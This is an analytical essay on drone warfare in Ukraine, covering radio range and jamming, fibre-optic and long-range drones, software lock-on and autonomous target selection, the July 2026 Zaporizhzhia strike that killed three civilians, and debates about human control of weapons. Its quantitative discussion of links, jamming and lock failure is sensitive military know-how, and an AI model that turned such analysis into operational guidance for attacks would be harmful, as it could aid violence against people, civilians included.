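With the pilot's antenna 5 metres up and the drone at 100 metres, *d* is about 50 kilometres, but it falls to about 13 kilometres when the drone is one metre above the ground. Trees, hills and buildings usually block the signal sooner. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from a vehicle parked 500 metres beyond a row of trees 15 metres high. The drone drops out of his antenna's line of sight about 15 metres above the ground. In a 30-degree dive at 100 kilometres an hour, this happens about 30 metres, or just over a second, before impact.

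Jajcay says that pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and relied on momentum to carry it there once the link failed. This worked poorly against a small target such as a doorway. If a building or hill was in the wrong place, the drone could not attack at all.

The third problem is delay. The operator in the earlier example, who ordered 2 metres per second of correction for every metre of error, could cope with a delay of half a second. If the link adds another 0.3 seconds, he loses control unless he steers more gently. Watling lists an extremely short delay among the things an FPV pilot needs. Analogue video has very little delay, which is partly why both sides still use it, but the enemy can often receive the same pictures. Ukrainian units intercept Russian video to see which targets the drones are approaching.

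Pilots have to stay still while flying, and the enemy hunts for them. According to Watling, Russian forces systematically attack Ukrainian drone pilots to push them farther back, which reduces their drones' reach beyond the front. Most FPV kills occurred within 3 kilometres on either side of the forward Ukrainian positions.

### Putting the pilot on a cable

The most successful answer to jamming has been a physical line back to the operator, as in the Sagger missile of 1973. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass fibre as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot as pulses of light. The drone emits no radio signal, so a jammer has nothing to block, and a hill between pilot and target does not interrupt the link. Forces News adds that the drone is harder to detect.

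Russia first used fibre-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that the Ukrainians there depended on a single supply road, which the drones watched and attacked. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. The drones contributed to these losses and the withdrawal, but the article doesn't separate their effect from that of Russian artillery and infantry.

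By mid-2025 Ukraine was copying the idea, and within months it had approved more than 80 designs of its own. Most of these drones could fly 10 to 30 kilometres. One Ukrainian unit has a model that reaches about 40 kilometres, and a manufacturer has shown a 50-kilometre spool.

Fibre has its own drawbacks. Standard telecommunications fibre, a quarter of a millimetre thick, weighs roughly 65 grams a kilometre. Thirty kilometres weigh about 2 kilograms without the spool, more than the largest warhead Jajcay describes, so the drone must be bigger or carry less explosive. The fibre can break if it catches on an obstacle, and it may tangle if the pilot circles or doubles back. Several pilots told Jajcay that they avoided fibre-optic drones for these reasons. But because these drones have no radio transmitter draining the battery, they can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass.

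The price of fibre has also risen, from about $4 a kilometre to nearly $30 according to UA.News, which brings the fibre for a 30-kilometre drone close to $1,000. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that a 50-kilometre spool went from about $300 to $2,500, while a basic radio-controlled FPV drone costs about $350. A Chinese investment bank expected drone makers to need 146 million kilometres of fibre in 2026. That estimate is probably too high, because it amounts to more than 22 kilometres for every FPV drone the two countries planned to build, including the radio-controlled ones, which use no fibre.

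High prices have led some Ukrainian makers to switch from fibre-optic control back to radio links, or to terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. But *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent.

A cheaper way to get signals over trees and hills is a relay, a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the target and passes the signals on. In the earlier example, a relay 300 metres up and 3 kilometres from the vehicle would have a clear view over the trees to the ground. It would help much less against jamming. The signal from 3 kilometres away would be 11 times as strong as from 10 kilometres, but the signal from a jammer of the same power 100 metres from the drone would still be 900 times as strong as the relay's.

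### Long-range drones

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven one-way drone that Russia first launched at Ukraine in September 2022 and later began making in its own factories. It flies at about 180 kilometres an hour and can travel well over 1,000 kilometres. Like the V-1, it is an aircraft-projectile. Early Shaheds used satellite and inertial navigation to fly to coordinates entered before launch. This was enough to hit a power station, but not a train or an air-defence launcher that could move before the drone arrived.

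Most long-range one-way drones never reach their targets. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that analyses Ukrainian air force figures, counted 886 hits from 5,131 Russian launches in December 2025, or 17.27 per cent, the third-highest monthly rate of that year. The total appears to include decoys, which Russia launches to distract the defences, so the rate for armed drones was higher, at about 29 per cent if 60 per cent of the drones were armed. Ukraine's long-range drones do no better against strong defences. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a RUSI report, says that about 10 of a salvo of 100 to 150 reach a well-defended target. Since most are shot down or jammed on the way, a pilot would have little effect on these rates unless he could steer around the defences.

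Both sides fire smaller unpiloted drones at targets tens of kilometres behind the front. Watling calls these drones "powered bombs" and is sceptical about them. Ukrainian units told him that they rarely succeed and are easy to intercept. They are still useful because the defender has to reveal air defences and use up interceptors to stop them.

A pilot cannot steer a Shahed over an ordinary radio link for most of its flight because the drone is beyond the radio horizon. With a ground antenna 10 metres high, the calculated radio horizon is about 200 kilometres for a drone flying at 2,000 metres and 54 kilometres for one at 100 metres. By 2025, Ukrainian specialists were finding cameras and radio modems in the wreckage of some Shahed-type drones, which suggested that operators were steering them.

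Russia used two methods to extend the link. One was Starlink, which works wherever the drone has a clear line of sight to the network's satellites. In early 2026 Ukrainian officials reported finding Starlink terminals on Russian attack drones. SpaceX, the private American company that runs Starlink, had not authorised Russian troops to use it, and in February 2026 it cut off their terminals. The drones' operators had depended on a service that SpaceX could withdraw without any jamming.

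The other method was a mesh network, in which drones relay orders and pictures to one another until they reach a drone within range of a ground station. Two drones flying at 500 metres can in principle communicate over about 180 kilometres, but the limited power of a small modem makes the practical range much shorter. The link can survive the loss of one relay if the signal has another route, but the method requires several drones in the air at suitable distances. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia began using mesh networks in 2025 and relied on them more after it lost Starlink.

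Ukraine faces a similar dependence. The Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal describes the Hornet, an attack drone that its pilot controls through Starlink. The drone can lose the signal when it manoeuvres sharply or dives steeply, as it may just before impact, and software then takes over.

### The attack on Russian airbases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked targets thousands of kilometres away with short-range drones. Lorries had carried the drones, hidden in wooden cabins, to places near several Russian airbases, one of them in Siberia. The cabin roofs opened and the drones took off. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the attack used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and Ukrainian accounts say that the pilots connected to them through Russian mobile telephone networks.

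This arrangement avoided the two main difficulties of long-range drones, because the drones did not have to cross Russia's air defences and a nearby telephone mast could provide the link. Some drones still lost the connection, and 24 Kanal reports that they continued along a programmed route and struck their designated targets automatically.

Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. Either way, the result depended on selecting particular aircraft at each base. The pilots could see which bombers were parked there that day, whereas a weapon flying to coordinates would have relied on an earlier photograph.

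### What a pilot can choose to do

An FPV pilot can follow a moving vehicle, switch to another or call off the attack by flying into an empty field. He also has more time to decide than a missile operator. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, compared with two seconds for a bomb at 250 metres per second. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, contrasts such a pilot with software, which compares the picture with stored examples but does not understand the situation. However, the pilot can no longer call off the attack once he loses the link to the drone, which often happens near the ground.

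The camera also limits what the pilot can recognise. FPV cameras have a wide view, often around 120 degrees, and analogue video shows about 600 separate points across it. A person half a metre wide therefore covers between one and two points at 100 metres and about seven at 20 metres, a distance the drone flies in 0.7 seconds. With only this view, the pilot might not be able to tell a soldier from a farmer until it was too late to turn away. A car is easier to distinguish from an armoured vehicle, and reconnaissance drones with zoom lenses can often show the navigator much more.

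Poor pictures could explain some civilian deaths, but the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found that operators had deliberately targeted civilians who were driving private cars, cycling, walking or evacuating, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. A separate UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province amounted to the crime against humanity of murder.

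Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to the mission's figures in UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian attacks in Ukrainian-controlled territory caused 89 per cent of these casualties (334 killed and 2,353 injured), according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*. The other 61 deaths and 282 injuries occurred in Russian-occupied territory, where the drones were presumably Ukrainian. These are minimum figures because the monitors count only casualties they can verify, and the UN has very little access to occupied areas.

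Deaths from short-range drones have since risen quickly from an average of about 10 a month over the 38 months to April 2025. Kyiv Independent reports that these drones killed 66 people in March 2026, more than any other weapon that month, and quotes the mission's head, Danielle Bell, as saying that half of the people killed in front-line regions were elderly. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that they killed 111 civilians and wounded 710 in July 2026, the mission's highest monthly total for this weapon.

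Both armies now fly far more drones than they did in 2022, so the rise does not show that pilots have become more willing to attack civilians. But an FPV pilot who follows a cyclist along a road can see him and spare him, which a V-1 crew firing at London could not do.

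## What happens when software takes over the last seconds, or chooses the target?

FPV pilots often lose the link to their drones in the last seconds of flight because a jammer or the ground blocks the signal. For about two years, both armies in Ukraine have flown some drones with software that can then finish the attack. A person usually still picks the target, an arrangement soldiers call last-mile autonomy. Russia has also begun launching drones that have no link to an operator and use software to pick the target.

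### Following a marked object

With last-mile autonomy, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears on his screen, marks it and lets go of the controls. The software stores the marked part of the picture and looks for the closest match in every new picture from the camera. If the best match is to the left of where the drone is heading, the drone turns left. The whole guidance loop runs on board, so it continues when the radio link drops.

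The American Walleye bomb worked on the same principle in 1967, but small computers have since made the method cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module with its own camera that fits other makers' drones, from $150, according to Hindustan Times. The software can also include a program, trained on pictures of vehicles, that looks for anything shaped like a lorry.

Software also reacts faster than a pilot. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is 20 metres from a lorry and can accelerate sideways at the rate of gravity. A pilot with a delay of half a second can move the point of impact by about 24 centimetres. Software with a delay of a tenth of a second can move it by almost two metres, which could be enough to compensate if the driver swerves.

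When the link drops, the pilot can no longer watch the picture, mark something else, take back the steering or turn the drone away. How long the drone flies alone depends on what broke the link. If a row of trees blocks the signal, the drone may fly alone for only a second. If a jammer on the target cuts the link 500 metres out, it flies alone for 18 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 25 metres or a car in a town to drive 250.

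Before this software existed, a lost link usually ended the attack. Jajcay's drone team in Ukraine lost 31 per cent of its sorties to enemy jamming. Jamming therefore worked as a crude abort, although the attackers had not chosen it and the drone still came down somewhere with its explosive. With last-mile autonomy, the drone continues its attack after losing the link. Designers could make it break off instead, but that would defeat the main purpose of the software.

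### How a lock can fail

The software recognises the target from a stored picture of how it looked a moment ago, so anything that changes or hides the target can break the lock. If a lorry drives behind some trees at 50 kilometres an hour, it should be about 28 metres further on after two seconds, and the software can look for it there. If the driver brakes behind the trees, the software may find nothing, or it may find a different lorry at that spot and follow it instead.

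The software can confuse similar objects even when they are in plain view. An analyst interviewed by UNN explains that it steers towards the object that most closely matches its stored image. In a convoy of identical lorries, it can choose the wrong one. This hardly matters if every vehicle in the convoy is military, but it matters a great deal if one white van is overtaking another and only one of them is the target.

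A lock can also drift. The target looks bigger and shows new details as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating its stored picture. If each new picture includes a little more of the wall behind the target, the drone may end up following the wall.

An inflatable tank can attract a drone with last-mile autonomy only if it first deceives the pilot, who may be able to check it with a reconnaissance drone's zoom camera. If he marks the decoy as the target, the software will follow it accurately.

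The pilot is also more likely to mark the wrong thing from far away. Through an ordinary FPV camera, an armoured vehicle six metres long spans only about three pixels at 500 metres. Modules with their own cameras may show more, and the navigator may have a better view from another drone. Marking the target from farther away helps the drone withstand jamming, but the pilot sees less of what he is choosing.

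### Do drones with the software hit more often?

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. (Brave1 is the government's organisation for supporting defence technology firms.) The ministry gave no starting number. Ukraine reported more than 800,000 drone strikes of all kinds by late June, so AI-guided strikes could still be a small share of the total. The increase also does not show that the software is accurate, because flying ten times as many of these drones at the same hit rate would produce ten times as many hits.

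The ministry also described its first large-scale trial of such systems under a single scenario. Seven firms took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A firm passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice in up to three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

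Passing the test is weak evidence of a high hit rate. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits 60 per cent of the time would pass about 65 per cent of the time. If all seven firms' drones were that good, six or more would pass in nearly a quarter of such tests. The result therefore fits a hit rate of 60 per cent almost as well as one of 90 per cent. The ministry does not mention jamming, decoys or other vehicles near the target. The test shows that several firms' drones can follow a moving vehicle from 500 metres, but it doesn't measure how often soldiers would hit one at the front.

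The Fourth Law makes the boldest claims. It says its module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone. The firm sells the module, so it has an interest in these figures. A fivefold increase is possible only if no more than 20 per cent of drones hit without the module. That matches the low end of RUSI's 2025 estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones reached their targets.

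Even doubling the hit rate would be difficult for a better team. Jajcay's team hit with 43 per cent of sorties and lost about 37 per cent to jamming or radio interference. If software had turned all of those losses into hits, the hit rate would have risen to about 80 per cent, slightly less than double. It could not have done so for every drone, because a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen a target has nothing to follow.

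The cost claim also depends on the price of the drone. A $150 module adds about 43 per cent to the price of a basic $350 FPV drone, and 10 to 20 per cent only if the drone costs $750 to $1,500. Even so, if the module doubled the hit rate of the $350 drone, each hit would cost about 29 per cent less.

Independent figures are hard to find. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates of up to 95 per cent for AI-assisted interceptor drones. The outlet is run by the Ukrainian state, and the figure is a best case. Interceptors also have an easier task, because an aircraft stands out against the sky and there are usually no bystanders next to it. RBC-Ukraine explains that the operator locks on to an enemy drone and the interceptor then flies to it by itself, which helps in bad weather or under jamming.

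None of these figures measures how often the drones hit the wrong thing. That would require recording every lock, whether the drone hit the object the pilot had marked, and, if not, what it hit instead. A count of successful strikes leaves out a drone that followed the wrong van into a bus queue, and attacks that a pilot would have called off if he had still been able to see.

### From one object to a kind of object

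A last-mile system has to find the same object again in each new picture. Software that chooses its own target has to judge whether anything in view belongs to a stored category, such as tanks or fuel tanks. The Israeli Harpy has picked out radars as targets for decades, but that is an easier task because few civilians operate air-defence radars. A camera has to separate military objects from civilian ones by their appearance, and many military lorries look like civilian ones.

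How often such software picks the right target depends on where people use it. Suppose it flags 95 out of every 100 military lorries and wrongly flags 1 out of every 100 civilian ones. On a supply road where half the lorries are military, about 99 per cent of the lorries it flags will be military. In a city where one lorry in a thousand is military, only about 9 per cent will be. The software's error rates are the same in both places, so a test on a proving ground cannot show whether it is safe to use in a city.

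The best known Russian drone of this kind is the V2U. It has been used in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. UNITED24 Media reports that the V2U can fly up to 80 kilometres and that Russian forces have used several together. The outlet also reports that the drone carries more than 100 gigabytes of pictures, which could let it select targets on its own.

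The size of this memory does not settle the matter, because most of it could hold maps that the drone uses to find its way. Uncompressed colour pictures of the ground that show details half a metre across take up about 12 megabytes per square kilometre, so 100 gigabytes would cover about 8,300 square kilometres.

In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write that nobody has fielded a drone that, given a goal, can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it. They say Russia's V2U comes closest, but they also call it "fully autonomous". The two statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" refers just to choosing a target, and people still decide where the drone goes and what kinds of thing it attacks.

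Russia has also put the V2U's computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, into other weapons. Tom's Hardware lists the S-71M cruise missile and a version of the Shahed drone. The same computer can help a weapon navigate, follow a marked target or choose one, so finding it in wreckage does not show which it was doing. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, told the BBC that Russia has sent AI-equipped Shahed-type drones against Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*. He added that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors, but gave no figure.

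Ukraine is moving in the same direction with the Hornet, its Starlink-controlled attack drone. Experts quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describe it as less closely supervised than 24 Kanal's account suggests. Nick Brown, of the defence publisher Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as the drones find them. Both accounts can be true if the drone has more than one operating mode, but Brown's description doesn't establish whether a person approves each target.

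UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until this summer, has said Ukraine is testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Tom's Hardware reports that the tests targeted fuel storage and military equipment.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia is a large city in south-eastern Ukraine, close enough to the front for Russia to attack it with the Molniya ("lightning"). This small drone has a plywood body and foam wings, and the materials cost less than $500, according to UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones*. An operator steers the ordinary version by watching video from its front camera.

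On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian government on electronic warfare, warned that Russia had begun using a different version in large numbers around the city. It had a camera and a computer but no antenna. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a UAV detector no longer saves you". The detectors people carry pick up radio signals, and this drone gave off none.

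On 6 July about six Molniyas flew into the city. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to clear a block of flats on its approach, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and the investigators who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, sets out the evidence. According to the investigation, the operators programmed the drones to fly to the station, where each drone's software was to choose what to hit. The most likely choice was the station's propane tanks. The city's air-defence commander, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, told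 the newspaper, "Machines are making decisions to strike."

People made several of the decisions, but reports differ on how much they decided. Hindustan Times says both that operators launched the drones towards the petrol station and that they sent the drones to an area without designating a target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that operators directed the drone to a specific station. If that is right, people chose to attack a petrol station in a city and the software chose only which part of it to hit. Perfect recognition would not have made this attack safe for civilians, because the object the software was looking for was at a civilian business.

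These three people died because the drone hit a building on the way to its target, not because the software mistook them for something else. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the block of flats and climbed, but one who had lost the link or was flying badly could have hit the same wall.

The clearest difference is that nobody could call off the attack. At 120 kilometres an hour, the top speed that UNIAN gives for a larger model, a Molniya needs at least seven minutes to reach the station from the front line. During that time the operators, like the crews who launched V-1s in 1944, could neither see the target nor send an order.

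### What investigators found and what they inferred

The evidence that the drones had no operator is strong. Some of the drones that reached Zaporizhzhia did not explode, and investigators found that these had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Air-defence crews detected no radio signals from the group. Radio silence alone would not rule out an operator, because a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable is silent too. Beskrestnov has said that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). However, none of the reports mentions a cable or spool in the wreckage.

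The evidence for what the software did comes from the Jetson computers. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so specialists could examine its contents. They found pictures of the terrain, which would have let the drone stay on course by comparing the ground below with a map. They also found code that they said showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

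Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. New York Times journalists photographed the computers in two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. But Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of what that drone's computer contained comes from Ukrainian officials, who have a reason to publicise Russian attacks on civilians. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* notes that Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident.

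The claim that the drone was heading for the propane tanks is an inference, because it hit a wall before anyone could see which object it would have attacked. A simpler drone that only matched the ground to a map and flew to fixed coordinates would also have had a camera and a computer but no antenna, and it could have hit the same wall. The code distinguishes the two explanations because it shows what the software could do, and the investigators reasonably concluded that the Russians had installed the software in order to use it. But the code does not show that the software had selected a target before the crash.

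### Was it the first case?

Bondar told the New York Times that nobody had previously documented a Russian drone killing civilians after choosing its target entirely by itself. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports more cautiously that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator. He said they were programmed to attack whatever they saw, and that they hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". UNITED24 Media says that his statements are the only evidence for these deaths. Even if true, his account does not contradict Bondar's claim, which covers only civilians and Russian drones.

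In an earlier case, in Libya in 2020, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link pursued retreating fighters, according to a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone, or whether they had been flying without an operator at the time.

Bondar's word "documented" also matters because a V2U could have killed civilians earlier without anyone being able to show that software had chosen the target. Russia had been using the V2U for well over a year by July 2026, and most one-way drones destroy themselves.

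Weapons had chosen their own targets before Zaporizhzhia. A German acoustic torpedo of 1943 steered toward the loudest ship it could detect, and in 1982 two Exocet missiles hit a merchant ship that the Argentine pilots had not picked out. The new element at Zaporizhzhia seems to be a program trained on pictures that was meant to choose among objects on the ground, in a city, with nobody watching.

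### Telling the two kinds of drone apart

From the ground, a drone following a target its pilot marked looks the same as one that has chosen its own target. Hindustan Times points out that both can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the last decision.

| What an outsider might find | A person marked the target | The software chose the target |
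|---|---|---|
| Radio signals in flight | Usually, until the link drops; none with optical fibre | None if the drone has no link |
| Antenna or fibre spool | Yes, if he marked it during the flight | Possibly |
| Camera and small computer | Yes | Yes |
| List of target types in the software | Possibly | Yes |
| Recording of a pilot marking the target | Possibly, but the attacker has it | No |

A missing antenna is therefore useful evidence that no pilot marked the target during the flight, because doing so requires some kind of link. The presence of an antenna is much weaker evidence that a pilot did, because some drones can work with or without one. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that the Khartiia brigade flies such a drone, the Bumblebee, and its wreckage would contain the same parts in either case. Even a list of target types is ambiguous, since the software might use it only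 to suggest targets for a pilot to choose from.

The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that the Russians had not encrypted the computers. Investigators probably won't have these advantages for long. Beskrestnov said that a Molniya brought down over the city soon after the attack had an extra circuit that would blow it up if anyone opened the top cover. The Russians could also encrypt the computers, since encryption is standard on ordinary phones and laptops.

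The attacker could release the recording from the pilot's screen to show that a person chose the target. Ukrainian units already submit video of their strikes to earn credit for them. But an army has little reason to publish a recording of a strike that killed civilians, and it could not prove that the recording showed the whole flight.

When a drone has no link to its operator, the attacker may not know much more about the strike than the victims do. The ten quadcopters used near Bakhmut sent back no video, so nobody could watch them attack. According to Kokhanovskyy, the operators had to fly other drones to the area afterwards to find out what the quadcopters had hit.

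## Who is in control of a weapon that finishes the attack itself?

People programmed and launched the drones that flew into Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and, by most accounts, chose the petrol station they flew towards, but nobody was steering them in flight and nobody could call them off. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about whether that counts as human control, and their answers affect which weapons a treaty would ban. The same question applies to the V-1s launched in 1944, because their crews also had no influence over them in flight.

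### Seven weapons compared

The table compares the Zaporizhzhia drone with six other weapons. The last column gives the time between impact and the last moment a person could change where the weapon came down.

| Weapon | Who chose the target | Who could call off the attack after launch | Who or what steered | Last human decision to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-1 | Commanders, who chose London | Nobody | Autopilot | About 22 minutes |
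| V-2 | Commanders, who chose London | Nobody | Gyroscopes for about a minute, then nothing | About 5 minutes |
| Ohka | Commanders chose the fleet, the pilot chose the ship | The pilot, but only by crashing elsewhere | The pilot | Under a second |
| Fritz X | The bomber's crew | The bombardier, while the radio worked | The bombardier | Under a second |
| Homing missile locked on before launch | The person who fired it | Usually nobody | The missile's sensor and computer | About 20 seconds |
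| FPV drone with lock-on | The pilot | The pilot, while the link holds | The pilot, then software | Up to 18 seconds |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Operators chose the petrol station, software probably chose the object | Nobody | Software | At least 7 minutes |

The times are rough estimates, based on a flight of 200 kilometres at 555 kilometres an hour for the V-1 and five kilometres at 250 metres per second for the homing missile. The 18 seconds for the FPV drone apply if the pilot locks on from 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour and the link fails at once. If the link holds and he can still break the lock, he can intervene until the last second or so, as the Fritz X bombardier could.

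The V-1 had the longest gap in the table and one of the simplest guidance systems, so the gap did not grow steadily as weapons became more automatic. How much the gap matters also depends on how much can change while the weapon is in the air. London was a fixed target during the V-1's 22-minute flight. A person walking at five kilometres an hour covers almost 600 metres in seven minutes, so someone could be several streets from the petrol station when a drone crosses the front line and beside the pumps when it arrives.

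### Control as steering

On the simplest view, a person controls a weapon if he steers it until it hits. By that standard, the only people in the table who had control were the Ohka pilot, the Fritz X bombardier and any FPV pilot who did not use the lock.

This view excludes too much. An artillery officer can't influence a shell after firing it, yet few people would say shells are beyond human control. A definition that groups every rifle bullet with the Zaporizhzhia drone does not help identify what is new about the drone.

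Steering also gives less power than it seems to. The officer guiding the bomb at Grdelica had a working link and a live picture, and the bomb still hit a train. And software is often better at steering. An FPV pilot who has chosen a lorry is more likely to hit it if software steers the last 20 metres. If control means getting the result one decided on, handing over the steering gives him more control.

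The best argument for keeping a person at the controls is that steering makes him watch the target until impact, so he may notice a child in time to turn away. But a TOW gunner, who only keeps his sight on the tank, also has to watch, and so does a soldier pointing a laser for a Brimstone. The important safeguard in these cases is a person who is looking at the target and can divert the weapon. With lock-on, the pilot can still watch while the link holds, but he no longer has to, and he may already be preparing his next drone.

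Steering a weapon also does not ensure that the person uses it lawfully. Russian pilots were steering the drones that, according to a UN commission, they used to murder civilians in Kherson province.

### Control as choosing, within limits

A second view is that control lies in the decision to attack. A person controls a weapon if they choose the target, understand what the weapon is likely to do, and limit how long and over what area it can act. Artillery and missiles that lock on before launch meet this test. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* uses this idea to argue that a fire-and-forget munition carries out a human decision rather than making one. The argument is weaker for missiles that lock on after launch. In 1982, Argentine pilots decided to attack the ships on their radar, but their Exocets hit a different ship.

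Limits on time and area can greatly reduce the danger from a weapon that searches for its own target. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, and there are two civilian lorries in every square kilometre. If the software wrongly flags one civilian lorry in 100, a half-hour search covers 25 square kilometres and 50 civilian lorries. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. A three-minute search covers only five lorries, which reduces the chance to about 5 per cent.

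The shorter search also finds fewer military lorries. Armies most want a searching weapon when they don't know where the enemy is, which is when tight limits reduce its usefulness most. The limits depend on someone judging correctly what lies inside them. At Zaporizhzhia the flight lasted only minutes and the target area, by most accounts, was a single petrol station, but the place was full of civilians.

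Software can also affect the choice of target before launch. War on the Rocks reports that in the American war with Iran earlier in 2026, the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which ran Anthropic's AI model Claude, to help generate and rank targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a reported 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several people can review targets at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each.

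In that war, American forces bombed a girls' school that they had mistaken for a military target. According to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, more than 100 people died, dozens of them children. The planning had involved an AI targeting system, but the United States has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot say whether the software contributed. NOTUS says the cause was reportedly outdated data, which was also partly to blame when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declined to comment on the strike and said that the military still relies more on intelligence reports, satellite pictures and human investigators than on AI to develop targets.

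### The V-1 as a counterexample

A human decision does not by itself make a weapon acceptable. People chose the V-1's target, launch time and range, and the missile selected nothing. Yet even among the missiles that reached the London region, half fell more than 12 kilometres from the aim point. A rule that only required a person to choose the target and launch the weapon would have permitted the V-1.

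Lawyers can reply that other rules already forbid such attacks, and that a requirement for human control would add to those rules rather than replace them. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. It also prohibits bombarding a city as if the separate military objectives inside it were a single target. Lawyers who make this reply are correct, but they concede that a human decision is not sufficient.

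Another reply is that the V-1's crews lacked meaningful control, because a choice of target means little if the weapon can't carry it out. They could choose to hit London but not a particular dock. On this view, control comes in degrees and depends partly on accuracy, so a commander who launches an accurate autonomous drone may have more control than a V-1 crew did.

Supporters of autonomous weapons welcome this conclusion. They argue that if software hits the tank and misses the house next door more reliably than a frightened gunner does, insisting on the gunner will kill civilians. The argument is good wherever the software is more reliable, but nobody has published figures on how often such software attacks the wrong thing in combat. The V-1 is also the wrong comparison, because commanders in 2026 can often use an accurate drone, steered by a pilot through an optical fibre, that lets them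 change their minds.

The third reply concerns responsibility. It was always clear who was responsible for the V-1 attacks, and that the people who ordered them expected to kill civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an autonomous weapon could break the link between an attack and the people responsible for it. If the machine makes a choice that neither its programmer nor its commander could predict or control, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to punish the machine.

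This worry applies poorly to Zaporizhzhia, where somebody sent explosive drones to a petrol station in a city. It applies better when a commander has good reason to expect only military vehicles on a road, and the drone he launches mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. He might not have been reckless, and the programmers might have tested the software properly.

### Control as a property of the whole system

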